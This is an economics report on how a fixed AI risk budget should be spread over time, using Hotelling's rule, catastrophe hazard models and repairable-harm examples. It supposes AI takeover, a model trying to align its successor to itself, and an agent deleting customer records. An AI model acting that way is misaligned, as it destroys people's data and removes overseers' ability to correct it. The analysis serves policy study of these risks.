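# When AI Safety Rules Should Be Strictest if Deployment Harms Can Be Corrected Later

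## What is being scheduled, and what counts as strict?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A company deploys one by putting it to use, whether it sells access to the public or runs the system inside the firm. Deployment brings benefits in software, research and everyday services, but it also creates risk. People can correct some of the resulting harm later, by withdrawing a model or repairing the damage, but other harm is permanent. A society that wants the benefits but also wants to limit the danger may set a *risk budget*, a cap on the total risk or expected harm that deployment may create over a stated period. It must then decide how to spread that total over time. Strict rules followed by loose ones can use the same budget as loose rules followed by strict ones, but society may still be better off with one order than the other. Most of the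 theory on such timing comes from resource economics and models of technology adoption. In 2026 economists also began to model *pacing*, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development.

### One percent per company per month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave a numerical example of a limit on AI risk. The Project is a nonprofit that had called a month earlier for delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. It offers four options for US regulation and considers a maximum risk threshold ideal if regulators can run it competently. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would set the limit, for instance 1 percent existential risk per company per month. The risk in question is an irreversible AI takeover, which would leave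 humanity disempowered and possibly extinct.

The 1 percent figure comes from a few judgments that the Project offers only as examples, about the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The Project supposes that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of takeover. With the regime, the chance might fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Divided among three frontier companies, that risk averages roughly 1 percent per company per month. The Project would set the monthly maximum above that average because the early months may carry less risk than the later ones.

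The figure is very high by the standards of other industries, as the Project concedes. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and for a far worse outcome. The 75 percent behind it is also at the high end of current opinion. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model on the Project's numbers but cites much lower estimates, including 25 percent for misaligned takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

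### From monthly risk to a total

Monthly probabilities cannot simply be added, because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. If the chance is 50 percent in each of two months, the chance of escape is 25 percent, rather than the zero that adding would imply. Economists therefore use the *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards can be added over a period to give the *cumulative hazard*, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of survival over many very short intervals.

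A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.386, and 40 percent to H = 0.511. A hazard can exceed one. For example, a hazard of 1.20 a month for one month gives a probability of about 70 percent.

The Project does not show how it arrived at 1 percent, but this report's reconstruction comes close. Dividing 0.511 by 54 company-months (three companies over 18 months) gives 0.0095, just under 1 percent. The same division for full speed gives about 2.6 percent. But a regime that slows development will stretch it beyond 18 months. Suppose it adds a year, roughly the time the Project thinks China would need to catch up if the United States halted. That makes 90 company-months, and an average of 1 percent in each gives H = 0.90, a 59 percent chance of takeover. Keeping that chance at 40 percent would require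 an average below 0.6 percent.

The total risk under a monthly cap depends on how long the cap runs and how close companies come to it, and any allowance they leave unused in a quiet month lapses. A budget on cumulative hazard over the whole period would bound the probability of catastrophe directly, and a quiet month would leave more of the budget for a dangerous one. In the main scenario of Gan's model, a joint hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all companies, over at most 30 months, guarantees only that the probability of catastrophe stays below 77.2 percent. The simulated risk can be much lower, at 8 percent under a policy that gives the first year entirely to safety research, even when that research is markedly less productive than the scenario assumes.

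Both kinds of limit assume that someone can measure the risk. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends that companies define how much risk is too much but base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds (levels of ability beyond which a system counts as too dangerous), because risk is harder to estimate reliably. The unsolved problems listed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) include how to tie acceptable risk to actual harms and how to account for risk that accumulates across the whole industry. The vocabulary is also unsettled. In *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI systems, a "risk budget" is an allowance divided among datasets, hardware and models, but not over time.

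### Two measures of strictness

*Stringency* means how strict the rules are at a given date. Environmental economists have struggled for decades to measure it. *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency* identifies four conceptual obstacles, including that regulation has many dimensions, and the Ecofiscal Commission's *Comparing Stringency of Carbon Pricing Policies* (2017) uses five metrics to compare Canadian provinces. For a risk budget, the two most useful measures are the risk permitted, which falls as rules get stricter, and the benefit given up to avoid one more unit of risk, which rises.

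The 1 percent cap shows why both are necessary. It permits the same risk however dangerous full-speed development is, but the reduction it requires varies. If full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of leading to takeover, companies must cut their average risk by more than half to comply. If the chance is 25 percent, full-speed H is only 0.288, or about 0.5 percent per company per month, and the cap requires no reduction in an average month.

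The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who gives up part of society's potential consumption to lower the hazard from its technology. As society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and survival is worth more, so the planner eventually sacrifices a growing share. In some variants of the model, the hazard still rises for a while because the technology becomes dangerous faster than the precautions reduce the danger. The figures below are invented but borrow the form of the paper's hazard function. In them, the hazard is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share of deployment that the rules allow.

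| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of unrestricted deployment | 100 | 400 |
| Hazard of unrestricted deployment | 1% | 4% |
| Share of deployment allowed | 80% | 50% |
| Risk permitted | 0.64% | 1.00% |
| Benefit given up at the margin, per percentage point of risk avoided | 62.5 | 100 |

These rules become looser if strictness is measured by the risk they permit, but stricter if it is measured by the benefit they give up. Under a fixed risk budget, a natural measure of the benefit given up is the *shadow price of risk*, which is the value of the benefits that one more unit of risk budget would allow.

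A *front-loaded schedule* is strictest at the start, a *rising schedule* tightens over time, and a *constant schedule* keeps the same strictness throughout. Which label applies depends on how strictness is measured. The schedule in the table is front-loaded by risk permitted and rising by benefit given up. The ceiling in Gan's scenario also changes label with the measure. It is constant by risk permitted, at 0.0492 a month. But full-speed hazard starts at 0.0047 a month, passes the ceiling only in month 13.1, and reaches 1.20 at the finish, so the companies will experience the ceiling as a rule that does not restrict them for the first year and then holds them back.

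### State hazard and step hazard

A rule that looks strict can also add to the risk, depending on where the hazard comes from. *State hazard* accrues with time spent at a capability level, because the longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* accrues with each advance to a higher level, when developers train a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The distinction is usually credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. An asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029 because it has more time to do so.

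Suppose a model carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month for the ten months it takes to develop its successor, and the advance to that successor adds a step hazard of 0.10, for a total of 0.20. A rule that halves the speed of development doubles the months but doesn't change the step hazard, so the total rises to 0.30. A full pause stops step hazard for as long as it lasts, while state hazard continues.

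What can make slowness pay is *safety knowledge*, the accumulated results of safety research, which lower the hazard of later models. Gan combines the pieces in one formula:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best current model, h the state hazard per month at that capability, k the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S the stock of safety knowledge. In the illustration above, the slower path is safer only if the ten extra months of research cut its total hazard by more than a third. The companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), assumes that a year of safety research at the usual effort multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36, which would easily meet that condition. But that number comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's guesses, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces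 hazard. If the research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. Gan finds that limits on research computing that stretch the 18 months to 30 would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

Another assumption is that step hazard depends only on how far capability advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard vary with the pace of progress raised to some power. If that power is one and safety policy doesn't change, speed doesn't affect the total risk of a given advance. Above one, faster progress adds risk, so slowing down is safer even if nobody learns anything from the extra time.

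### Stopping, reversing, repairing and compensating

In this report, *correction* means stopping, reversing, repairing or compensating for a harm after deployment. If an AI agent with access to a firm's computers starts deleting customer records, switching it off stops the harm but does not recover the records already lost. Restoring them from a backup reverses the harm. Without a backup, staff can repair some of the damage by rebuilding records from invoices and old emails, but this is slow and leaves gaps. Paying customers compensates them for their losses but does not bring the records back. *Residual harm* is the harm that remains after the best available correction.

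Withdrawing a model often stops further harm but does not undo the harm already done. The AI Futures Project says that if a company catches its model trying to align the next model to itself instead of to humans, the company should "un-deploy" the offending model and wait for good mitigations. But if the tampering has already changed the next model, switching off the old one will not reverse the change.

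A takeover cannot be corrected afterwards, because every kind of correction needs people who still have the power to act. The Project contrasts early signs of takeover, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, with late ones, such as a billion deaths. It warns that governments may lose the ability to intervene well before the late signs appear, so it wants assessors to estimate risk in advance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise calls for evaluation before deployment where consequences are severe and hard to reverse, and for preserving the means to intervene.

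The scheduling question therefore has different answers for repairable harms and takeovers. If the firm loses its records in March, it can still decide in April whether to use AI agents at all, and its loss is the cost of correction plus any harm that remains. The date of a repairable harm matters because the means of correction may be better or worse by then. A takeover in March wipes out every later benefit of deployment and every later decision about it, so its date determines how much is lost.

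## How should a fixed risk budget be spread over time if harm is permanent?

Society can carry on after some permanent harms. If an AI agent leaks a patient's medical records onto the internet, nobody can make them secret again, but hospitals stay open. Suppose a country decides that AI agents may leak at most 10 percent of its patients' records over ten years. A leak uses up the same amount of this budget whenever it happens, and the country must choose how much leaking to risk each year. Economists have studied this problem in mining, where an owner has to decide how fast to dig up a fixed amount of ore. The application to AI risk and the worked numbers below are this report's own derivation.

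### Moving risk from one year to another

Let e(t) be the risk permitted per year at time t, and E the total risk permitted over the whole period. Permitting e yields a benefit B(e, t), and society discounts later benefits at rate r. Permitting more risk allows more deployment, but the marginal benefit B′, the benefit from one more unit of risk, falls as e rises because a sensible regulator allows the most valuable uses first.

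Suppose that leaking slightly more would allow benefits worth $100 million this year or $103 million next year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, next year's $103 million is worth about $98 million today, so the country gains by moving some of next year's risk into this year. As it does so, this year's marginal benefit falls and next year's rises. It should stop when next year's is exactly 5 percent higher, since no further move can then bring a gain. The same reasoning applies to any two dates, so the best schedule satisfies

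B′(e, t) = p₀ × exp(rt)

Here exp is the exponential function, written this way because e stands for risk, and p₀ is the initial shadow price of risk. This is Hotelling's rule, which Harold Hotelling published in 1931 for exhaustible resources. A mine owner can sell a tonne of ore now and invest the money, or leave the ore in the ground. Both choices pay equally well only if the value of the ore rises at the rate of interest.

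The rule has predicted resource prices poorly. Kronenberg (2008) notes that its simplest form assumes perfect information and costless extraction, and is clearly refuted by actual prices. A regulator would use the rule to plan rather than to forecast, but would still need to know in advance roughly how valuable risk will be in later years.

### The argument for a rising carbon price

Hotelling's rule is also the standard argument for a rising carbon price. A carbon budget fixes the total carbon dioxide countries can still emit, so each tonne emitted today leaves one less for later. *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) derives a carbon tax that grows at the interest rate if the planner only wants to meet the budget as cheaply as possible. The tax grows more slowly if cutting emissions gets cheaper with experience. *Cumulative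 carbon emissions* (2017) likewise finds that the cheapest way to stay within a carbon budget follows the simple Hotelling rule.

The size of the budget is a separate decision from how to spread it over time. In *The safe carbon budget*, Frederick van der Ploeg (2018) calculates the size from a temperature limit, the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds, and the chance of failure that governments will tolerate. With a 2°C limit, the budget from 2015 onwards is 1,228 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if governments accept a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit, and 766 billion if they accept only a 1 percent chance. The discount rate does not affect the size of the budget, only how the planner then spreads it.

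Uncertainty complicates the second step. In *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle*, Gollier (2024) points out that many climate models produce carbon prices that grow by more than 7 percent a year, far above the interest rate. Part of the explanation may be that cutting emissions early saves the most money in futures where people are already rich, which makes it a risky investment that has to earn a premium. In Gollier's main case, the interest rate is about 1 percent and the expected price growth is about 3.5 percent. Saving a risk budget for later could be risky in the same way. If permission to take risk turns out to be most valuable in a future that AI has already made rich, a saved unit brings the most benefit when people need it least, which weakens the case for strict early rules.

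### A rising price does not settle how much risk to permit

Under Hotelling's rule, strictness always rises over time if it is measured by the benefit given up. The permitted risk can still rise, fall or stay constant, because the value of deployment also changes.

A simple benefit function shows this: B = exp(gt) × ln e. Doubling the permitted risk always adds the same amount of benefit within a given year, and that amount grows at rate g as AI becomes more useful. The marginal benefit is exp(gt)/e. Setting it equal to p₀ × exp(rt) gives

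e(t) = exp((g − r)t) / p₀

so permitted risk changes at the rate g − r. If benefits grow more slowly than the discount rate, permitted risk falls. If they grow faster, it rises, and the strictest limits on risk come first.

The schedules below are for the country with a 10 percent risk budget over ten years and a 5 percent discount rate. The price is the marginal benefit of one percentage point of risk.

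| Growth of benefits, g | Permitted risk per year, start → end | Price of risk, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.27% → 0.77% | 0.79 → 1.30 |
| 5% | 1.00% → 1.00% | 1.00 → 1.65 |
| 10% | 0.77% → 1.27% | 1.30 → 2.14 |

The price rises by 65 percent over the decade in every row. The starting rate of permitted risk, p₀, is set so that the total over ten years is 10 percent. With g = 0, for instance, the total is 7.87 times the starting rate, so p₀ must be 1.27 percent.

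With this benefit function, the permitted risk does not depend on how dangerous the technology is, so a model that leaks twice as many records per task should do half as many tasks in the year. Other benefit functions would not give such a simple result. The schedule would be flatter if the value of extra deployment fell faster as deployment increased, and if that value never fell, the country should use the whole budget when the discounted benefit of risk is highest.

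The order in which the risk budget is spent matters little in these examples. In the first and last rows, a constant risk of about 1 percent a year does as well as the best schedule if the total budget is 10.1 percent instead of 10. Even if the best schedule is reversed, a budget of 10.4 percent is enough to make up the loss. The order matters much more when benefits grow fast. If they grow 35 percent a year, permitted risk should rise from 0.16 to 3.2 percent, and a constant schedule would need a budget of 13.6 percent to do as well.

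Growth could be even faster. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development multiplies computing power by eight over 18 months and the quality of each unit of AI service by ten. Customers' monthly benefit is proportional to the square root of computing power times quality, so it grows about ninefold. If the marginal value of risk grew nearly that fast, discounting at 5 percent would hardly affect the schedule, and most of the risk budget should be spent near the end.

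### A catastrophe that ends everything

For an AI takeover, which wipes out all later benefits, let e be the hazard and E the limit on cumulative hazard. Let J be the continuation value, which is the expected discounted value of everything society will enjoy from now on, given that no takeover has happened yet. B has to include everything people enjoy in a year, not just what AI provides, because a takeover would end all of it.

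Over a short interval, permitting a hazard e brings in B. It also carries a chance e of losing J, and uses up e units of budget, each worth p. The regulator should therefore choose e to make B − eJ − ep as large as possible, which gives

B′(e) = J + p

One more unit of risk must bring enough benefit to cover both the expected loss of the future and the budget it uses up.

The price p now grows at r + e rather than r. A saved unit of budget is useful later only if society survives to use it, so its value must rise fast enough to make up for both the delay and the risk of not surviving. Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, also find that the hazard adds to the discount rate in a model of abrupt climate change. A higher discount rate normally weakens the case for acting early, but not in their model, because climate policy controls the hazard. When the economy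 is growing, the best policy in their model ends greenhouse gas emissions entirely at a finite date.

J grows at r + e for the same reason, except that it loses the benefits people have already enjoyed. Its change per year is (r + e)J − B. Adding the two parts gives the growth of the marginal benefit:

growth rate of B′ = r − (B/B′ − e)

The term in brackets shifts risk to later years. It is positive whenever extra risk brings diminishing returns and life without the risk is worth something. A takeover in the first year would destroy all ten years of benefits and everything after them, whereas people would already have enjoyed nine years of benefits before a takeover in the tenth. It is therefore better to keep risk low in the early years, so the strict rules come earlier than they would under Hotelling's rule.

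Suppose that benefits do not grow, the discount rate is 5 percent and the hazard is 1 percent a year. Suppose also that everything people enjoy in a year is worth six times the marginal benefit of a percentage point of hazard. Then B/B′ is 6 percent and the term in brackets is 5 percent, which exactly cancels the discount rate. Permitted risk stays at 1 percent throughout the decade instead of falling from 1.27 to 0.77 percent. If a year were worth eleven times that marginal benefit, permitted risk would be rising by 5 percent a year at a hazard of 1 percent.

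An equation of this form appears in Cropper (1976), *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, which considers a society that lives off a resource of unknown size. If the society takes too much, the resource runs out and welfare drops to zero permanently. Discounting favours using the resource early, while what Cropper calls a "conservation motive" favours holding back. With a zero discount rate, planned use rises over the whole period. Cropper adds in a footnote that a planner who only caps the probability of running out faces the ordinary fixed-stock problem again. Similarly, capping total risk by itself leads to Hotelling's schedule, and risk moves later only if the regulator also counts what the catastrophe would destroy.

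Ippolito (1980), in *Investment in Health*, finds the effect within a single person's lifetime. Each unit of a hazardous good, such as a drive without a seatbelt, carries the same small chance of immediate death. A rational consumer in the model never cuts back with age and may abstain entirely when young, because an old person has fewer years left to lose and is more likely to die soon of something else. Ippolito leaves out any discounting beyond the chance of dying. Such discounting would favor consuming more when young.

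### When the date of the catastrophe hardly matters

Ippolito's consumer takes more risk with age because the remaining future shrinks. A society's future need not shrink over ten years, and it may become more valuable if society expects to grow richer, which can be a reason to tighten rules over time. How strongly the argument favours taking risk later depends on how much of the total value people enjoy within the period.

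If companies use up the whole risk budget, every schedule gives the same chance of reaching the end of the period without permanent harm. That chance is exp(−E), where E is the cumulative hazard, so it is 90.5 percent when E is 0.10. The world after the period therefore adds the same expected value under every schedule, however valuable it is. Only benefits within the period can make one schedule better than another.

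If the future is very valuable, the push must also be small whenever the budget is a constraint. A society that weighs the loss of its future against the benefits of deployment will use its whole budget only if B′ is at least as large as J. Suppose J is worth 1,000 times a year's benefits. Then, if the whole budget is used, B/B′ cannot exceed 0.1 percent a year, and B′ again grows at almost exactly r. If B′ is smaller than J, society should leave some of its budget unused, so a very valuable future is mainly a reason for a smaller budget.

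The AI Futures Project's period of danger lasts only 18 months if AI development proceeds at full speed. If the future is worth 100 years of present benefits, an AI takeover in the first month does about 1.4 percent more harm than one in the last. Discounting at 5 percent a year would raise the benefit needed to justify a given amount of risk by less than 8 percent over the same months. Neither effect helps much in deciding how to divide a risk budget over so short a period, and the growth of benefits matters far more.

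Over decades the discount rate matters more. An EA Forum post, *'The AI Dilemma'*, puts US and UK government discount rates at roughly 2 to 4 percent, while people who give great weight to the far future often prefer less than 1 percent. One argument for a positive rate, which Tsur and Zemel attribute to the economist Nicholas Stern, is that something else, such as a meteorite, might wipe out humanity first. The discount rate r should include such dangers because AI policy cannot change them, but it should exclude the hazard from deployment, which the formulas already count as e.

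### Is a fixed total the right target?

A leak in year ten counts as much toward the cap on leaked records as a leak in year one, but the country discounts the benefits of year ten. Hotelling's price rises only because of this difference. If the country discounted later leaks at the same rate as later benefits, the price of risk would be constant.

It is reasonable to count early leaks as worse, because a patient whose records leak in year one has nine more years in which an employer or a blackmailer might find them. Suppose each unit of leaked records does damage worth D every year forever, which is worth D/r at the time of the leak. Under the cap, the best schedule then satisfies B′ = D/r + p. Since D/r is constant and only p grows at rate r, the marginal benefit rises more slowly than under Hotelling's rule, and the country permits less risk early on.

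Van der Ploeg's carbon price has the same two parts. One reflects the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide and grows with the world economy, and the other reflects the scarcity of the budget and grows at the real interest rate. Policymakers who ignore the damage get a price that rises too quickly. Coppens and Venmans (2023), in *The welfare properties of climate targets*, measure the difference for warming of 1.5°C in 2100. Under Hotelling's rule, the carbon price would grow at 2.76 percent a year. When they count the damage along the way, the best price starts at $210 a tonne, and its growth rate rises from 1.2 percent a year in 2020 to 2.4 percent by 2080.

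The cost of using a fixed target depends on what it limits. In the 1.5°C case, a cap on cumulative emissions comes very close to the best possible path, with warming peaking at 1.61°C instead of 1.60°C. A limit on the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, applied only from 2100, allows too many emissions early on and costs $29 trillion over the century. The cumulative cap does so well partly because rapid emission cuts are expensive, which keeps all the paths similar in the first years. Companies can withdraw an AI model much faster than a country can replace its power stations, so a fixed risk budget for AI may not come as close to the best path.

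The alternative is to weigh each risk against its benefit without setting a total. In the notation above, p is then zero and the condition is B′ = J. *'The AI Dilemma'* explains a simple model of this kind by the economist Chad Jones. In the model, society leaves a powerful AI switched on for as long as the extra growth is worth the yearly chance of extinction. It should switch the AI off once the value of a year of life, divided by annual consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, the threshold is ten times annual consumption. A year of life in the United States today is worth about six times annual consumption, which is below that threshold.

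How much total risk this allows depends heavily on how welfare rises with consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, Jones's rule keeps the AI on for 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction. If every doubling instead halves the remaining distance to a maximum level of welfare, the rule stops the AI after four and a half years, with a 4.4 percent chance of extinction. These figures are this report's calculations from the post's starting values. No experiment can settle which assumption is right for people far richer than anyone alive today.

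Coppens and Venmans give a similar reason for the popularity of fixed climate targets, which spare modellers from estimating damage that is notoriously hard to measure. Gan also avoids putting a value on damage, by reporting lost services and the probability of catastrophe separately. But uncertainty remains under a cap. Gollier finds that a rigid carbon budget makes future carbon prices very uncertain, because they have to adjust to every surprise about the cost of green technology.

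A regulator can keep the cap and still account for early harm doing damage for longer by using a lower discount rate, a remedy that Coppens and Venmans cite from earlier climate research. If benefits are constant, lowering the rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would reduce the leaks permitted at the start from 1.27 percent of the country's records a year to 1.05 percent, and raise those permitted at the end from 0.77 percent to 0.95 percent.

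## What changes when harm can be repaired later?

A hospital can correct a wrong medical record, but it can't undo a leak. Suppose the AI agents that update patients' files sometimes enter a false allergy or drop a prescription. Each error can lead to wasted tests and delayed treatment until someone fixes it. Doctors catch some errors at the next appointment without special effort, and clerks can correct others by comparing the files with older copies. The country must again decide how much harm to risk each year, but the best schedule now depends on how the repair works. The model and its numbers are original to this report, although most of the model's parts come from the economics of pollution.

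### The cost of an error that will not last

Let D now be the number of uncorrected errors. It grows with the permitted risk e. It shrinks as errors disappear by themselves at rate δ and as clerks correct m of them a year:

dD/dt = e − δD − m

Each error does damage θ a year while it lasts. Let q be its shadow cost, which is the present value of all the damage from one more error today. Over a short interval the error does some damage, and society then still faces the rest of its cost, reduced by discounting and by the chance that the error has disappeared. This gives

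dq/dt = (r + δ)q − θ

If nothing changes over time, q stays at its long-run value, θ/(r + δ). With damage (θ) of $100 a year, a discount rate (r) of 5 percent and natural recovery (δ) of 20 percent a year, an error costs $400. Without natural recovery, it would cost $2,000.

The regulator should permit risk up to the point where the marginal benefit B′ equals q, the price of risk. Without a cap on the total, there is no budget to use up, so this price stays constant instead of rising as it does under Hotelling's rule. With the benefit function from the leaked-records example, permitted risk grows at the growth rate of benefits minus that of the price. Since the price is constant, permitted risk grows as fast as the benefits do.

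If the country does set a risk budget, it has to decide whether corrected errors still count toward it. If they do, repair frees no room in the budget, so part of the price again rises at the discount rate. If they don't, correcting old errors makes room for new ones. The examples below use a limit on uncorrected errors only.

### Harm that heals by itself

Suppose the country requires only that no more than 10 percent of its records are wrong at any time, and ignores damage below that limit. An error made four years before the country reaches the limit has a 45 percent chance of still being uncorrected when it does. Early errors therefore count less toward the limit than late ones, and the price of risk rises at r + δ, or 25 percent a year, until the country reaches the limit.

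If benefits do not grow, the best schedule lets AI agents corrupt 6.1 percent of records a year at the start. It tightens to 2 percent after about four and a half years and stays there, because that is the share of all records that correct themselves each year once corrupted records reach the limit. The best schedule for permanent leaks tightened far less over a decade, so natural recovery greatly strengthens the case for loose early rules.

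Chakravorty, Magné and Moreaux, in *A Hotelling Model with a Ceiling on the Stock of Pollution*, find the same growth rate for the price of pollution from coal when the pollution decays naturally and a government caps the amount in the air. Dietz and Venmans (2017) call this the "augmented Hotelling rule" and describe a challenge to it, which is that if warming lags well behind emissions, the least-cost carbon price starts even lower and then rises sharply at the last minute. Errors that do harm only when a patient next falls ill would have a similar lag.

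A very loose start is sensible only if errors below the limit do no damage. If each error does $100 of damage a year, the price cannot start below $400, however far away the limit is. This damage makes the price start higher and grow more slowly, like the damage-adjusted carbon tax in *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions*.

### Repair at a constant price

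Now suppose clerks can correct any number of errors at a cost of c each. The country should never give up benefits worth more than c to avoid an error, because it could allow the error and pay c to correct it. The price of risk therefore cannot exceed c.

It may still be better to leave an error alone. Waiting a year saves the interest on the correction cost c, and the error may disappear by itself. Together these benefits are worth (r + δ)c, while the delay causes θ in damage. Correcting at once is therefore better if c is below θ/(r + δ), which is $400 here. Each correction costs $300, so clerks should correct errors at once, and the price of risk is $300 at every date.

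The case is different when something harmful, such as pollution, does no damage below a limit. In a model by Chakravorty, Magné and Moreaux, pollution can be cleaned up at a constant unit cost. However low that cost is, clean-up takes place only while pollution is at the limit, because cleaning up earlier would spend money before it was necessary.

The ten-year example shows how this changes the schedule. Suppose errors never disappear by themselves, do no damage below the 10 percent limit, and cost 1 per percentage point to correct, in the same units as the price. Suppose also that benefits do not grow and the discount rate is 5 percent.

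| | Permitted risk per year | Price of risk |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.27% → 0.77% | 0.79 → 1.30 |
| Repair, with the limit in force throughout | 1.50% → 1.00% in year 8, then constant | 0.67 → 1.00, then constant |
| Repair, with the limit in force only at the end | 1.65% → 1.00% | 0.61 → 1.00 |

In the middle row, the country reaches its limit after 8.1 years and then corrects errors as fast as the agents make them. In the last row, it lets errors build up to 13 percent and corrects the excess at the end. This is an *overshoot*, meaning that the country exceeds the limit but intends to come back under it later.

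In *Alternative carbon price trajectories can avoid excessive carbon removal*, Strefler, Kriegler and colleagues (2021) find much the same pattern in a detailed model of energy and climate. If governments may never exceed the carbon budget for 2°C, the best carbon price rises at the discount rate until net emissions reach zero, then dips and returns to a similar level by 2100. The price in 2025 is $36 a tonne, compared with $23 if governments may overshoot the budget as long as they meet it in 2100. Overshoot reduces the cost from 0.85 to 0.66 percent of consumption, but it temporarily takes warming above 2°C and requires about twice as much carbon removal at the end of the century.

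Applying Hotelling's rule after repair has become available is more expensive in the model. If the price keeps rising at the discount rate after net zero, the cost goes up to 1.06 percent of consumption, partly to pay for removal that the target does not require. The flat price is less reliable for the stricter 1.5°C target, because governments must cut emissions so fast that the best price drops sharply after net zero.

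Cheap repair also encourages more initial harm. *The Path to Net Zero Emissions* finds that, with enough room to store captured carbon, cheaper removal increases the optimal total amount of fossil fuel extraction. A hospital whose clerks can correct errors cheaply should likewise accept more errors from its agents, even though fewer will last.

### Repair at a fixed cost

Repair often costs nearly the same no matter how much there is to fix. A hospital that has to check all its files pays about the same whether 1 or 10 percent of them are wrong. Keohane, Van Roy and Zeckhauser (2007) study this kind of repair in *Managing the quality of a resource with stock and flow controls*. They report that Harvard's chemistry department paid $95 to ship a 5-gallon container of hazardous waste, but only $320 for a drum that held eleven times as much.

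In their model, a manager looks after a valuable asset that gradually deteriorates. The manager can slow the deterioration, at a marginal cost that rises with the effort, or pay a fixed sum to restore the asset to good condition. One of their examples is the Longfellow Bridge between Boston and Cambridge, which needs more maintenance as it ages. But there is little point in filling its cracks shortly before a new bridge replaces it.

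Keohane and colleagues prove that the manager should restore the resource whenever its quality falls to a certain trigger level. Prevention should increase as quality declines, reach a peak, and then fall to zero just before restoration. They also prove that having the option to restore lowers the optimal level of prevention at every quality level above the trigger, unless prevention is already at its maximum. Restoration erases the difference between a poor condition and a slightly worse one, so the manager gains less by preventing the last bit of decline. The option lowers optimal prevention even if restoration is extremely rare.

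Suppose an audit every two years corrects all the errors in the hospital's files. An error made just after an audit costs $157, one made six months before the next audit costs $47, and one made the day before costs almost nothing. The price only falls as the next audit approaches, because every error does the same damage. In the bridge example, the price rises first because each further crack does more harm than the last. Medical errors could work that way too, if doctors stopped trusting the files once enough of them were wrong.

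The price falls to zero only if extra errors add nothing to the cost of the audit. Otherwise, it falls to the cost they add. If that added cost is high enough, the manager should never restore and should rely on prevention.

Two simulation results are counterintuitive. A manager who cares more about the future may do less to prevent deterioration when quality is already poor, because a faster decline brings restoration sooner. The best tax on deterioration can also be lower when deterioration is faster. In hospitals, this would mean auditing more error-prone agents more often but setting weaker limits on them. But restoration always succeeds in the model, and an audit that misses the worst errors would not justify relaxing the limits.

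A tax at the model's price would also raise roughly enough money to pay for restoration. Revenue and restoration costs differ by about 1 percent or less in most of the simulations, but by around 35 percent when deterioration is very erratic.

Software patches have a similar cost structure, because a company can write a patch once and send it to every customer. *Sell First, Fix Later* models a vendor that can release a product early with more bugs or spend longer testing it. Patching gives the vendor a reason to release early and fix the bugs once the market is larger. Even so, a monopolist in the model releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, so an early, buggy release doesn't always mean a company is taking too much risk.

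### Harm that spreads until someone finds it

Errors may also multiply. Another hospital may import a faulty file, or an AI agent may copy a false allergy into a new treatment plan. If each error produces κ new ones a year, the equation for its cost becomes

dq/dt = (r + δ − κ)q − θ

With κ at 15 percent a year, the long-run cost of an error rises from $400 to $1,000. If κ is greater than r + δ and nobody ever finds the errors, the formula gives no finite cost, because the damage grows faster than discounting and natural recovery reduce it. In practice, the damage would stop growing once few correct records were left to corrupt.

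Suppose instead that κ is 40 percent, and that clerks eventually find each error and all its copies and correct them for $300 each. The original error then costs $849 in damage and corrections if this takes three years, and $456 if it takes one.

Early errors cost more than late ones only if they have longer to spread. If clerks take equally long to find both, an error in year one costs as much as an error in year nine, so spreading alone is not a reason for strict early rules. Early errors spread for longer when all errors wait for the same audit, or when detection improves. If the time to find an error falls from three years to one over the decade, the price of risk falls from $849 to $456, so the rules should start strict and loosen. They should tighten over time if errors become harder to find, for instance because agents write more plausible files.

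*Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes* (2020) studies delay in a model where infections grow exponentially without control and the cost of control depends on its intensity. In this model, letting infections rise and then forcing them back down costs more than holding them constant. *The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion* (Olson and Roy, 2003) likewise finds a stronger case for eradicating an invasive species when it grows faster.

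But early repair is not always best, even when harm spreads. Olson and Roy cite evidence that removing the last 1 to 10 percent of an invasion may cost as much as removing the rest. If controlling each animal is much cheaper when there are many, it can be best to let the invasion grow before acting. *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (2026) similarly finds that eradication should begin only once the population is large enough for the benefit to exceed the cost of the first effort. Searching ten million hospital files for ten errors may also be very expensive. The hospital then has to rely more on preventing errors, or accept that they will spread until they are common enough to find.

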